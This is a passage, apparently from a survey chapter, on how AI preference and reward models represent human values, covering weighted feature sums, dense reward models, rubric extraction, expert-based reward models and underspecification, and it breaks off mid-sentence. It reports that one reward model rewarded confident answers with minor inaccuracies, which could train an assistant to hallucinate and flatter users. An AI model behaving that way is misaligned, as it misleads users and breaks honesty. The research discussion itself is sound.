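3. The language model groups the reasons into themes and condenses them into a short list of features, each with a name and a description of its low and high ends.
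4. For each feature, the language model compares many pairs of options and says which has more of it. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed, and the program discards inconsistent verdicts. A Bradley-Terry model turns the rest into a score for every option.
5. A regression finds the direction in a 4,096-number embedding that best reproduces those scores. To score a new option on the feature, the program multiplies its embedding by this direction and adds up the results.

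For everyday moral dilemmas, the ten features included moral integrity, privacy, social harmony and respect for tradition. For films, they included emotional depth, humour and suspense. The researchers then ran one experiment in each domain, with 450 participants for the dilemmas and 449 for the films, and each participant made 20 choices. To measure accuracy, the program repeatedly fitted a person's weights to all but one of their choices and predicted the remaining one.

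The named features were 8.1 points more accurate than a *random projection* on the dilemmas and 6.8 points more accurate on the films. A random projection uses ten arbitrary directions in the same embedding, so both models had ten weights to learn. It is a weak baseline, and all participants shared one random set, which may have been unusually poor by chance. Principal components are a stronger baseline because they are the ten directions along which the options vary most. The named features were more accurate than the principal components on the dilemmas and about equally accurate on the films.

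Ten unnamed directions can therefore predict film choices as well as ten named ones, so the names don't explain the accuracy there. Neither experiment measures how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model, because Wojtowicz and colleagues never compare their features with the full embedding. The ten features capture only about 15% of the variation between options in each domain, and the other 85% might contain a lot that matters to people or almost nothing.

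The method may also suit some subjects better than others. For chatbot answers, 15 features captured just 6% of the variation and overlapped heavily. The researchers did not test those features on people.

### Correcting the weights in words

Names do allow people to correct the model. In two of the three versions of each experiment, the program followed every choice with three inferences, such as "You value Tradition Adherence". One group could keep or remove each inference. Another could change its level, with five options for films that ran from "prefer to skip" to "love". The program combined these responses into a set of weights, w̄, and then looked for the final weights w that made this total as small as possible:

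misfit to the choices + (λ/2) × ‖w‖² + (μ/2) × ‖w − w̄‖²

The misfit is the usual logarithmic penalty, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The middle term keeps the weights small, and the last term keeps them close to what the person said. A larger μ gives the person's corrections more influence relative to their choices.

This is how much the corrections changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same features and no corrections:

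| | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove, tuned settings | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Change the level, tuned settings | +2.3 | +2.6 |
| Keep or remove, settings used live | +1.8 | +0.1 |
| Change the level, settings used live | +1.1 | +0.5 |

For the tuned figures, the researchers chose λ and μ using other participants' data. All of those gains are statistically significant, and the loss of 0.7 is not. With the settings used during the experiment, which gave the corrections more influence, only the gain of 1.8 is significant. People's corrections contain useful information, but a developer has to learn how much weight to give them, and the researchers recommend a pilot study with about 50 people for each new domain.

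At the end, participants compared two summaries of their preferences, one that used their corrections and one that ignored them. Every group preferred the corrected summary, including the film group, which could only keep or remove inferences. That group favoured it by an average of 1.07 on a six-point scale that ran from negative to positive. They also rated its predictions as more accurate, although the corrections had not improved accuracy. They may have recognised what they had just told the program. A user's judgement that a profile looks right therefore does not show that it predicts better.

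### Why a few features suit a few choices

Twenty choices say little about 4,096 weights. A standard result in geometry, Cover's counting theorem, makes this exact. If someone answers n questions, each with two options, there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of answers. A weighted sum of k features can match some of them perfectly and not others. As long as no question's features can be built from a few of the others', the number it can match is

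2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, k−1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things from a. For 20 choices:

| Features | Patterns that some set of weights matches |
|---|---|
| 2 | 40 |
| 10 | 524,288 (half of all patterns) |
| 20 or more | 1,048,576 (all patterns) |

If two features match all 20 of a person's choices, that is strong evidence that the features matter, because two features would almost never match random choices. A model with 4,096 features would match all 20 even if the person had tossed a coin, so its perfect fit is not evidence that its features matter. Many different sets of weights match the choices equally well, and the model's predictions depend on which set the fitting procedure selects.

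Even ten features are a lot for 20 choices, which may be why extra information helped. In the experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, corrections helped most after the first few choices and less as choices accumulated. The medicine example also has few judgements for its number of features, with four judgements and two features. For 8 of the 16 possible patterns of judgements, some pair of weights fits perfectly, so the perfect fit is weak support for the assistant's theory about risk and privacy.

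The advantage of a short list of features shrinks with more data, as the earlier analysis of estimation error implies. It also depends on which features are listed, because two features unrelated to a person's reasons will predict badly even when data is scarce.

### What a sum cannot express

A weighted sum adds each feature's points regardless of the other features. The weight on sustainability was misleading because one number had to cover both questions where sustainability was relevant and questions where it wasn't. Adding a feature for the situation doesn't solve this. For example, the patient's request for privacy might count for less if he was confused when he made it. But his confusion is the same whether the assistant tells the daughter or keeps silent, so a feature called "confused" adds equal points to both options and can't change which one scores higher.

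The developer needs a feature for the combination, such as "protects privacy that he requested while confused". Such combinations are called interactions. Ten features form 45 pairs and 32 features form 496, so a sum that includes every pair is hard to read and needs far more choices to fit. ArmoRM's gating network can instead lower the weight on privacy when the prompt mentions confusion, but nobody can read the rule it follows. Calderon and colleagues accept that their linear model may miss interactions, and say they chose it because a linear model with few features is easier for people to understand.

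A single weight on risk also can't represent a threshold. Going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 8 to 9, even if the patient doesn't care at all about risks below 6. This makes no difference in the four medicine cases, but suppose telling also earns 3 points because the daughter has asked for news and 2 because she lives nearby. With a weight of 1 on risk, telling her about the vitamins now scores 6, against 5 for privacy, so the assistant phones her about something the patient considers trivial. The developer could replace the risk score with a yes-or-no feature, "risk of 6 or more", but someone would have to choose the cut-off or collect enough choices to estimate it.

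A weighted sum can reproduce a strict ranking of values, at least when every feature is either present or absent. Each value needs a weight greater than all the lower weights combined. For three values, weights of 4, 2 and 1 are enough, and for Schwartz's ten the top weight would be 512. This works only because the lower values have a maximum total, and a feature that can grow without limit will eventually outweigh anything ranked above it.

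For the same reason, a sum has no absolute prohibitions. Suppose the patient says that the assistant must never tell his employer about his health, and the developer gives that option a penalty of 20 points. The rule holds until the reasons in favour of telling add up to more than 20, which could happen when the developer adds new features for sick pay or safety at work. The developer can't learn the right penalty from the patient's choices either. If he refuses every time, a larger penalty always fits his choices slightly better. Only the regulariser stops the penalty from growing, so its final size reflects the developer's settings and not the patient's values.

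The safer design removes forbidden options before calculating any scores. But the assistant would have to ask the patient which options those are, because a record of refusals looks the same whether he has an absolute rule or has never been offered enough to change his mind.

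## Dense preference models and attempts to describe them in words

A developer who builds a weighted sum has to specify every feature, combination and cut-off. A dense preference model instead uses a neural network that learns from the choice data what to measure and how much it matters. The network can respond to anything in the text, including features nobody has a name for.

### From text to one number

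Researchers call the row of numbers that a language model makes from a text its *hidden state*. Normally a final component uses it to predict the next word. To make a reward model, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, developers remove this component and put a single linear layer in its place. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so the new layer needs 4,096 weights:

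score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

This formula has the same form as the care assistant's weighted sum. But nobody chose or named the h's, and each one depends on the whole prompt and answer through billions of earlier calculations. A single h also needn't mean anything on its own. If someone rotated the 4,096 axes, like turning the grid on a map, and rotated the weights to match, every score would stay the same. A large weight on h₇₁₂ therefore doesn't identify a quality that raises an answer's score.

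Training uses Bradley-Terry comparisons and usually adjusts the language model as well as the new layer. The size of each correction depends on one minus the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so a choice the model already predicts with 98% confidence barely changes the model.

Some developers freeze the language model and train only the last layer. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) did this for images and text. The trained layer had a few thousand parameters, yet the largest version of the model beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on a benchmark for judging images and text. A few thousand parameters can't hold much knowledge, so most of the knowledge behind the model's judgments must have been in the language model before any training on comparisons.

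The paper also points out that scores for different prompts aren't comparable, because only differences between scores matter in Bradley-Terry training. If "tell the daughter" scores 3.1 in the insulin case and 2.2 in the vitamins case, that doesn't show that the model treats the insulin as more urgent.

### What a dense model can pick up

Suppose the patient says, "She's got enough on her plate this week." A model with named features can't use this hint unless somebody has built a feature for it. With enough examples, a dense model can learn that such remarks usually go with a choice for silence, and that they count for less when the patient sounds confused.

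Wang and colleagues, who divided a reward model into specialised experts, also used one large public collection of preferences to compare several kinds of model, including ones with named features. An ordinary dense score predicted 83.5% of held-out choices. SARM, which uses sparse-autoencoder features, predicted 75.7%, and the feature-naming method of Movva and colleagues predicted 60.4%. These two methods achieved 77% and 31%, respectively, of the dense model's gain over guessing. The comparison probably favours the dense score, because its hidden states came from a network that other researchers had already trained as a reward model.

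Dense models also remain close to the top of the general benchmarks. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-RM*, compared them with language models that judge answers directly or apply a *rubric*, meaning written grading criteria. The table shows four of the systems:

| System | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (dense, 8 billion parameters) | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
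| Auto-Rubric (written criteria, 32 billion) | 82.3 | 88.1 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3.5 asked directly (27 billion) | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
| Skill-RM (27 billion) | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |

*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes RewardBench 2 as a set of 1,865 cases, in most of which a system must pick the one good answer out of four. RM-Bench tests whether a system notices small differences in content and ignores style, and JudgeBench tests whether it recognises correct answers.

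In Skill-RM, a language model follows a written procedure. It looks up the criteria that apply, runs checks such as executing code, and records its evidence for each criterion in a form a person can read. Skill-RM's average score is slightly higher than the dense model's, but it has more than three times as many parameters and works through many steps, while the dense model needs a single pass.

Dense models do much worse at checking explicit instructions. On a benchmark that ranks answers by how well they follow instructions, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model had an average rank correlation of 0.13 with the correct order, compared with 0.52 for Skill-RM. If there are no ties, Skywork put about 57% of pairs in the right order and Skill-RM put about 76%.

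They also often fail to predict what a particular person prefers. On *Personalized RewardBench*, a Skywork model with 3 billion parameters picked the answer that suited the user 61% of the time for art and entertainment and about 70% for lifestyle questions. The best model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76% in every domain. Larger models were not always more accurate, as one developer's 7-billion-parameter model beat its 20-billion-parameter one in all three domains.

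Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer, which gives developers a practical reason to keep using dense models. *RRC* (2026) trained two reward models on the same preferences, one dense and one that writes out its verdict. The second was much better at ranking answers, but using its output as the score for training an assistant brought only marginal improvements.

These benchmarks give little information about which answer a model favours when both are acceptable. A high score also doesn't guarantee fairness, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), a study of leading reward models.

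### The best and worst words

Anyone with a copy of a dense model can test how it scores particular answers, though nobody can read its values from its weights. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words, word fragments, symbols and bits of code that a language model works with, and each of the ten models has roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

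Two models from the same developer ranked words very differently. The one built on Google's Gemma 2 gave its highest scores to "love" and words such as "wonder" and "hope". It also gave a high score to "sonder", a word that a writer coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The model built on Meta's Llama 3.2 ranked "freedom" first, followed closely by "opportunity" and "discovery".

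The bottom of the rankings was more troubling. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence. The Llama model gave its lowest scores mainly to fragments of code, but it ranked "homosexuals" second to last in its entire vocabulary. Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the rejected answers of safety training data, so the models learned to penalise the words themselves. Developers document their training data too poorly for outsiders to confirm this.

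The researchers also compared the models with 12,515 users of EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. These users had made about 1.8 million choices. The average rank correlation between a model and the users was 0.29, while the models' average correlation with one another was 0.55. Users ranked "Universe" first, and the models ranked it 320th on average. "Black people" ranked around 203rd for users and 6,591st for the models. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and another ranked "Sports bra" first. ArmoRM, which scores qualities such as honesty and safety separately, ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first.

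The website's visitors aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models didn't, so some of the disagreement may be harmless. The models' tendency to give common words higher scores is harder to defend, since a word's frequency is a poor reason to call something the *worst* thing ever. On that question, the tendency remained statistically significant in eight of the ten models after the researchers accounted for how positive each word was. Language models learn how common words are when they learn to predict text, and the researchers suspect that this knowledge influences the scores.

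Reward models normally score paragraphs, so a low score for a one-word answer doesn't prove that a model would mark down a thoughtful answer containing that word. Still, the audit found preferences that nobody had deliberately built in and that benchmark accuracy had not revealed.

### Values that come with the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced the contrast between "love" and "freedom" to the language models the two reward models were built on. The developer had used the same preference data for both. The researchers used psychologists' word lists for *agency* (individual goals, with words such as "success") and *communion* (relationships, with words such as "family"). Across 27 positive questions like the original one, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did,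 and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on 27 questions about the worst thing.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. The gap was widest at the start and stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. In further runs with different amounts of data, the two models came close together after roughly 100,000 comparisons, but models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. A Llama and Gemma pair from other researchers differed markedly even after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training included a term that preserves the original model's language ability and may also have preserved its leanings.

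The same difference exists in the language models before anyone turns them into reward models. To find the words that most distinguish Llama from Gemma, Christian and colleagues gave each possible answer this score:

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the probability that Gemma gives the word, and q is the probability that Llama gives it. If Gemma gives "freedom" 5% of the time and Llama gives it 40% of the time, the score is 0.225 × 2.08 = 0.47. The first factor, the average of p and q, keeps the score low for words that neither model would give. In the main comparison, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" had the lowest, apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that the researchers tried.

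This could matter for the care assistant, which has to balance a man's independence against his ties to his daughter. A care home would never collect 100,000 judgements from its residents, so how the assistant balances the two might depend partly on whether the developer built it on Llama or Gemma. Nobody has tested whether a model's preferences among single words carry over to decisions like this one.

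### Searching for a rubric that matches

Single words reveal odd preferences but don't describe the reward model as a whole. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a report from OpenAI, presents a method meant to produce such a description, called Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO). ARGO searches for a rubric that leads a language model judge to the same verdicts as the reward model.

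For each pair of answers, the reward model gives a probability p that the first is better, and the judge gives a probability q. ARGO looks for the rubric with the smallest average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If the reward model says 80% and the judge also says 80%, the divergence is 0. It rises to 0.09 if the judge says 60%, and to 0.83 if the judge says 20%. ARGO therefore penalises a reversed verdict far more than a difference in confidence. The search repeats four steps:

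1. A language model writes candidate rubrics, each with criteria, descriptions and usually a scoring scheme.
2. The judge applies each rubric to a set of answer pairs, and the program measures how closely its verdicts match the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics like the ones that scored well.
4. The program rewrites the writer's instructions to reflect what worked and what didn't.

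OpenAI applied this to two reward models. One had learned from Population A, people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other from Population B, experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The rubrics differed in revealing ways:

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| First criterion | Address the request head-on | Give exactly what was asked, with few extras |
| Place of accuracy | Fourth of eight criteria | Second of six |
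| When information is missing | Penalise refusing to guess | Ask one targeted question or state assumptions |
| Tone | Confident and affirming | Natural, without excessive validation |

Population A's rubric rewarded concrete content even if it contained "minor inaccuracies". Sodhi and colleagues warn that an assistant trained on this signal could learn to hallucinate confidently and to flatter its users, as a GPT-4o update did in 2025. The two populations saw different prompts and answers, so differences between their rubrics don't necessarily reflect different values.

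ARGO found a similar problem in a reward model for web pages. The rubric put visual layout and typography ahead of usability, and in one example the reward model gave the better-looking page a higher score even though its buttons were broken. A developer who reads this rubric knows to test separately whether the page works.

### What 76% and 64% measure

For Population A, rubrics trained on the reward model's verdicts were about 76% accurate, while those trained directly on users' choices were about 64% accurate. Both sets of rubrics are readable, so the 12-point gap can't be due to legibility.

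The likely explanation is noise in the users' choices. Suppose 70% of users would prefer the first of two answers. A raw label records one user's choice, so it will favour the second answer 30% of the time. The reward model has learned from many similar comparisons and can give a steadier estimate, perhaps close to 70%. With raw labels, a poor rubric can beat a good one by luck and send the search in the wrong direction.

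Sodhi and colleagues define accuracy as agreement with the original reward model, so the 76% doesn't measure how often the rubric predicts users' choices. Suppose the original reward model predicts 72% of those choices, about as many as InstructGPT's reward model predicted for the contractors it was trained on. If the rubric disagreed with the original reward model at random, it would predict about 61% of users' choices. The disagreements are probably mostly on close calls, in which case the rubric would do better than that. To find how much accuracy is lost by using a legible rubric, OpenAI would have to test the rubric and the reward model on the same users' choices, and the report doesn't include this comparison.

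The 76% is more useful as a measure of how completely the rubric describes the reward model. A coin toss would match half of the reward model's verdicts, so the rubric gets about halfway from chance to full agreement. Nearly a quarter of the verdicts depend on something the rubric leaves out or the judge applies differently.

### The judge behind the rubric

ARGO's rubrics for Population B became simpler as the search went on. Early ones had rigid caps, such as a maximum overall score of 3 for answers that help someone cause harm. Later ones gave each criterion a percentage weight, with 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. The final and most accurate ones dropped most of these rules and, like lists of principles, left an opaque language model to decide how to combine the criteria. Readers can learn from these final rubrics which criteria matter, but much less about how much each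 one matters.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows why a rubric's weights matter, using the example of someone who asks how to get to campus. One answer names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other recommends a single option in a few words. Each meets a different two of the rubric's four criteria. The first answer wins 70 to 30 if its two criteria count for 35% each, but loses by the same margin if they count for 15% each, so the rubric can't determine which answer is better unless it gives the weights.

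The researchers tested whether judges follow this limit. They told six language models which of two answers was better on each of five criteria, and instructed them to name a winner only if no criterion favoured the other answer. All six models were correct every time when the criteria didn't conflict. But on 1,345 cases where they did, the models named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time. Whenever a model chose the same answer after the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, it chose the one that most criteria favoured, although the instructions explicitly forbade deciding by majority.

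Models that reason before they answer nearly eliminated the problem, with two violations in 9,720 judgements. But better reasoning can't recover a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. When GPT-6.1-sol read ordinary answers and a rubric with no rule for conflicts, it picked a winner without stating its assumption in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion shifts with the other criteria in the rubric, even when the answer being judged stays the same. Deleting "confident tone" from Population A's rubric might therefore also change how the judge scores accuracy. Sodhi and colleagues say it is unclear how reliably such an edit would change the behaviour of an assistant trained with the edited rubric.

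### Dividing the score among experts

Developers can also change the training so that the model has more distinct parts to describe, as Wang and colleagues did with their specialised reward model, a *sparse mixture of experts*. Each expert is a linear layer that reads the same frozen hidden state, and the router, which sees only the prompt, divides a total weight of 1 among them:

score = π₁r₁ + π₂r₂ + … + πₖrₖ

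Each r is one expert's score for the answer, and each π is that expert's weight. With ordinary training, this structure doesn't make the model any easier to read. The router gave all five experts nearly equal weights, and the experts favoured much the same answers. The extra terms that made the experts specialise are three regularisers:

- *Local sparsity* penalises the router for spreading its weight on any one prompt. The penalty is 1 if all experts count equally and 0 if one expert decides alone.
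- *Global balance* penalises the router for relying on the same few experts across many prompts. Without this term, it could satisfy the first one by sending everything to a single expert.
- *Diversity* penalises experts whose preferences between answers are correlated. The average correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.01.

The researchers trained the model on Reddit answers from academic, professional, cooking and fiction forums, without labels for which forum each question came from. They measured *expert purity*, the share of an expert's 50 highest-weighted questions that belong to its main category. For the last column of the table, they trained the models on a different dataset and adapted them with 50 examples of a new preference.

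| Model | Accuracy | Expert purity | Gain from personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single dense score | 70.71% | – | – |
| Experts without the regularisers | 72.88% | 60.8% | 9.57 points |
| Experts with the regularisers | 70.18% | 84.8% | 25.81 points |

The regularised model was only half a percentage point less accurate than the single score that most developers use, a difference of about eight of the 1,497 test pairs. It was slightly more accurate on the larger collection of preferences, at 83.8% against 83.5%.

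Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the two sets of experts to the router. On academic and professional questions, the router often didn't give the most weight to the expert best suited to the question. Accuracy also depended on the settings, falling to 66.2% in one run with stronger penalties.

The large personalisation gain came from a test in which the right choice depends on which quality a user wants, such as humour or scientific rigour, and often conflicts with what most people prefer. The regularised model began at 46%, worse than guessing, and reached 72.1% after the 50 examples, while the other version reached 53.5%. On a dataset organised by user, the regularised model gained only 2.5 points, and the other version lost 0.7. Separate experts clearly help a model switch to a different quality, but there is much weaker evidence that they help it learn a particular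 person's values.

### What an expert favours

High purity still doesn't reveal what an expert likes in an answer, and most of the same team addressed this gap two months later. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, measure how much each expert contributes to a choice:

contribution = expert's weight × (its score for one answer − its score for the other)

Suppose one expert has 90% of the weight in the insulin case but scores telling at 2.0 and silence at 1.9. It contributes only 0.09 in favour of telling. A second expert with 10% of the weight scores telling at 1 and silence at 4, so it contributes 0.30 in favour of silence, which outweighs the first. Someone who looked only at the router's weights would study the first expert and miss the one that determined the result.

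The new method finds the pairs of answers where each expert contributed most, has a language model describe what those pairs have in common, and uses regularisers adapted to work on contributions. On Reddit data, an expert agreed with the whole model on 93% of the pairs chosen to represent that expert, up from 62% with the earlier method. Accuracy fell from 70.4% to 68.6%.

The descriptions are still rough. They correlated with the experts' behaviour on new examples at 0.42, up from 0.34. Removing an expert changed the model's choice in only 7% of the pairs meant to best represent that expert. The descriptions also don't cover the hidden state, which comes from a Llama-based reward model. Models in that family kept their preference for agency after more than 630,000 comparisons, and even a perfect account of the 20 experts wouldn't explain how the network had processed the text.

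### Using a dense model to repair a readable one

A developer can also let a readable model make the decisions and use a dense one to find the readable model's mistakes. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) developed this method on 15.2 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare.

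The obvious way to improve a readable model is to look at the cases where it differs most from what people chose. In a large dataset, many of these are flukes. If y is what people chose, f is their true tendency and g is the readable model's prediction, then:

average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + noise

A developer wants to find where a readable model's predictions differ most from the true pattern in people's choices, but can see only how they differ from the raw choices, which are noisy. A neural network trained on enough data can come closer to the true pattern than the raw choices do, so Agrawal and colleagues compared the readable model with the network instead of the data.

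The readable model's largest error was on a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 people chose to run over four humans and spare a dog and three cats. The readable model had predicted 11.5%, and the network 16.8%. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of people chose to sacrifice the humans, so the 99.4% was almost certainly an error in the data. Adjusting the readable model to fit that figure would have made the model worse.

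The network's disagreements with the readable model revealed a flaw in the readable model, which was a weighted sum with points for each kind of character and penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. In some dilemmas, the car would hit a person crossing illegally unless it swerved into an animal crossing legally, and the two penalties together outweighed the difference in points between the person and the animal. In one such case, the readable model predicted that 70% of respondents would let the person die and the network predicted 27%. The actual figure was 30%.

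The researchers added a principle that favours humans over animals regardless of the other circumstances. They then refitted the model and looked for new disagreements. After four rounds of this, the model's accuracy had risen from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's. The gain was small, but people could discuss what the new features meant. For example, the principle about humans and animals failed when the human was a criminal. In a new experiment, participants saved criminals from the car 11% to 28% less often than other people when the alternative was a dog. Two other patterns from the analysis also largely held up in new experiments.

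The Moral Machine suits this method unusually well. Each dilemma is fully described by 42 numbers, so the network doesn't have to interpret language, and few other topics have data on 15 million decisions. The readable model also grew longer with each round and eventually included combinations of three conditions.

A more general predictor can reduce the need for data. *Centaur* (2024) presents a language model fine-tuned on choices from many psychology experiments. Its developers used it to find gaps in a readable model of how people chose between products in a study with fewer than a hundred participants. The revised model fitted the choices as well as Centaur did. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) used a second language model to make the revisions, and the resulting readable model predicted choices about as well as the noise in them allowed.

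For the care assistant, a developer could look for cases where a dense model correctly predicts silence but the weighted sum predicts telling. The patients in those cases might all have already told their doctor about the missed dose, which would suggest a new feature, "doctor already knows". But if the dense model's prediction came from a leaning in its base model, the developer would be copying that leaning into the readable one. The developer can find out by asking patients about a few new cases, as Agrawal and colleagues did with their participants.

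## Why models that predict equally well can rest on different values

A value model that uses only report length predicts all four medicine cases correctly, and so does one that weighs risk against privacy, but their predictions differ on a fifth case. In that case, the patient misses his epilepsy medicine, the risk is 9, and the report is two lines long. The risk model correctly predicts that the person will say "tell", while the length model predicts silence.

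A held-out test may contain very few cases where length and danger point in different directions. Suppose they point the same way in 970 of a developer's 1,000 reports. If the developer sets some of the reports aside for testing, the length model will be right about 97% of the time. Its errors all fall in the other 3%, which includes every short report of a grave danger. Testing on more reports with the same mix would give about the same accuracy.

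*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) gave this problem its usual name. A training method is *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently under stress tests designed to reveal the differences. Rudin welcomes having many good models because it makes a readable one easier to find. But it also means the developer can't tell from a high score which of these models the training has produced.

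### Six rules for a hospital visit

To see what a model has missed, researchers need to know what it should have learned, and with human values nobody does. In 1993, Bench-Capon, in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, got around this by inventing a welfare benefit. It pays the travel costs of pensioners who visit a husband or wife in hospital, and an applicant must meet six conditions:

1. Be at least 60 (women) or 65 (men).
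2. Have paid four of the last five contributions.
3. Be married to the patient.
4. Not be absent from the UK.
5. Have no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. Live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

A program generated applicants, half of them eligible, and small neural networks learned to classify them as eligible or ineligible using 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones. The networks classified about 99% of new applicants correctly but had not properly learned the rules on age and distance.

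The networks could classify applicants accurately without using some of the six rules because the ineligible applicants failed 4.1 conditions on average. Someone who was too young had usually also missed contributions or had too much money, so a network could reject them for another reason. Four of the six rules are enough to classify 98.95% of these applicants correctly.

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and ran each version 50 times. They also built tests that isolate a single rule. In the age test, for example, every applicant meets the other five conditions, so only age and gender decide the answer. The table shows average accuracy for their simplest network:

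| Test | Trained on 2,400 ordinary cases | Trained on 50,000 ordinary cases | Trained on 50,000 redesigned cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary applicants | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Ineligible applicants fail exactly one rule | 72.4% | 81.0% | 98.5% |
| Age rule only | 52.1% | 60.2% | 98.5% |
| Distance rule only | 50.1% | 64.4% | 97.2% |

Half the applicants in the distance test are eligible, so a network that approves everyone scores 50%. The network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases did almost exactly that. The second row also fits the idea that the network missed some rules. A network that applied four rules perfectly and ignored the other two would approve every eligible applicant and reject two thirds of the ineligible ones, scoring 83%.

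In the redesigned training data, each ineligible applicant fails exactly one rule, so a network can't use another failure to identify that applicant as ineligible. Training on only 2,400 redesigned cases raised accuracy on the two single-rule tests by roughly 30 points, more than training on 20 times as many ordinary cases did. With 50,000 cases, the redesign hardly changed accuracy on ordinary applicants, so anyone measuring only that accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the redesigned data.

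The redesign worked less well in the original 1993 experiment. After it, the networks scored about 98% on applicants who failed a single rule, but they began approving women at about 45 instead of 60, and men at about 50 instead of 65. In the replication, the networks trained on 50,000 redesigned cases began approving applicants at the right ages.

The networks could learn both rules. When Steging and colleagues reduced the problem to the age and distance rules and removed the irrelevant facts, networks with two or three hidden layers scored 98% or more on both single-rule tests, even with ordinary training data. The difficulty came from the full problem's data, in which the answer could nearly always be predicted from failures of other conditions.

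The same pattern appeared in a real body of law, the Dutch rules on when someone must pay for damage they have caused. Networks trained on about a third of the possible cases were right at least 96% of the time overall. On a test of whether the act could be blamed on the person, they scored between 91% and 94%, only a few points above the 87.5% that a network would have scored by always answering "must pay".

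The experiment used tiny networks and artificial cases, so its figures don't describe what current AI systems can learn. But it shows that a model can score 99% while ignoring a third of the rules. Developers can also use its method of varying one consideration while holding the rest fixed. The method works on any model, readable or not, but only for considerations they have thought of.

### Values and styles that come together

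Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, applied a similar method to values and large language models. In their example, a healthcare assistant's user keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, and these doctors all happen to specialise in family medicine. The assistant could conclude that the user wants thorough explanations or wants family doctors.

The benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose. It uses 11 values, including justice, avoiding harm and tradition, and 20 superficial preferences, such as formal or informal language. Each test has two stages:

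1. The language model reads up to 40 choices by one user, who always prefers, say, an AI agent that avoids harm and speaks formally to one that promotes justice and speaks informally.
2. It then predicts the user's choice between an agent that avoids harm and speaks informally and one that promotes justice and speaks formally.

In the first stage, the value and the style predict every choice equally well. A model that followed either one would score perfectly on a held-out test of similar pairs. Only the second stage shows which one the model relied on.

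Across nine models, the predictions followed the value 30% of the time and the style 70%. Every model followed the value less often than the 50% expected from guessing, from 23% for GPT-4.1-mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. More examples made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. The rate fell to 25% when the models reasoned step by step before answering, apparently because the reasoning was often about the superficial features. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the rate only to 33%.

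The models followed the user's value 51% of the time when the user preferred tradition and 42% of the time when the user preferred universalism. They could recognise the values well enough when Ashkinaze and colleagues told them which ones the options expressed, but they seemed unable to infer from the choices alone that a value motivated them.

Whether 30% is a failure depends on what one thinks the right answer is. Some users do care more about tone than about which of two moral principles an agent favours, and the choices in the first stage can't rule this out. The researchers accept that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction, and that real values and styles rarely coincide perfectly. Human volunteers checked the materials but weren't asked to infer a value from the examples, so there is no human rate for comparison. The result supports the narrower conclusion that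 these models tended to follow the surface feature when choices left the question open, and that a developer who wanted them to follow the value would have had to supply more than choices.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, well behind those of late 2026, and nobody appears to have published results for newer ones.

### One set of choices, many possible motives

A fifth medicine case or a swapped pair can separate two explanations that happened to coincide. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that some explanations would survive every such test. They describe a person with two parts. The *reward function*, R, is what the person wants. The *planner*, p, is the process that turns wants into choices, including all of the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's behaviour, π:

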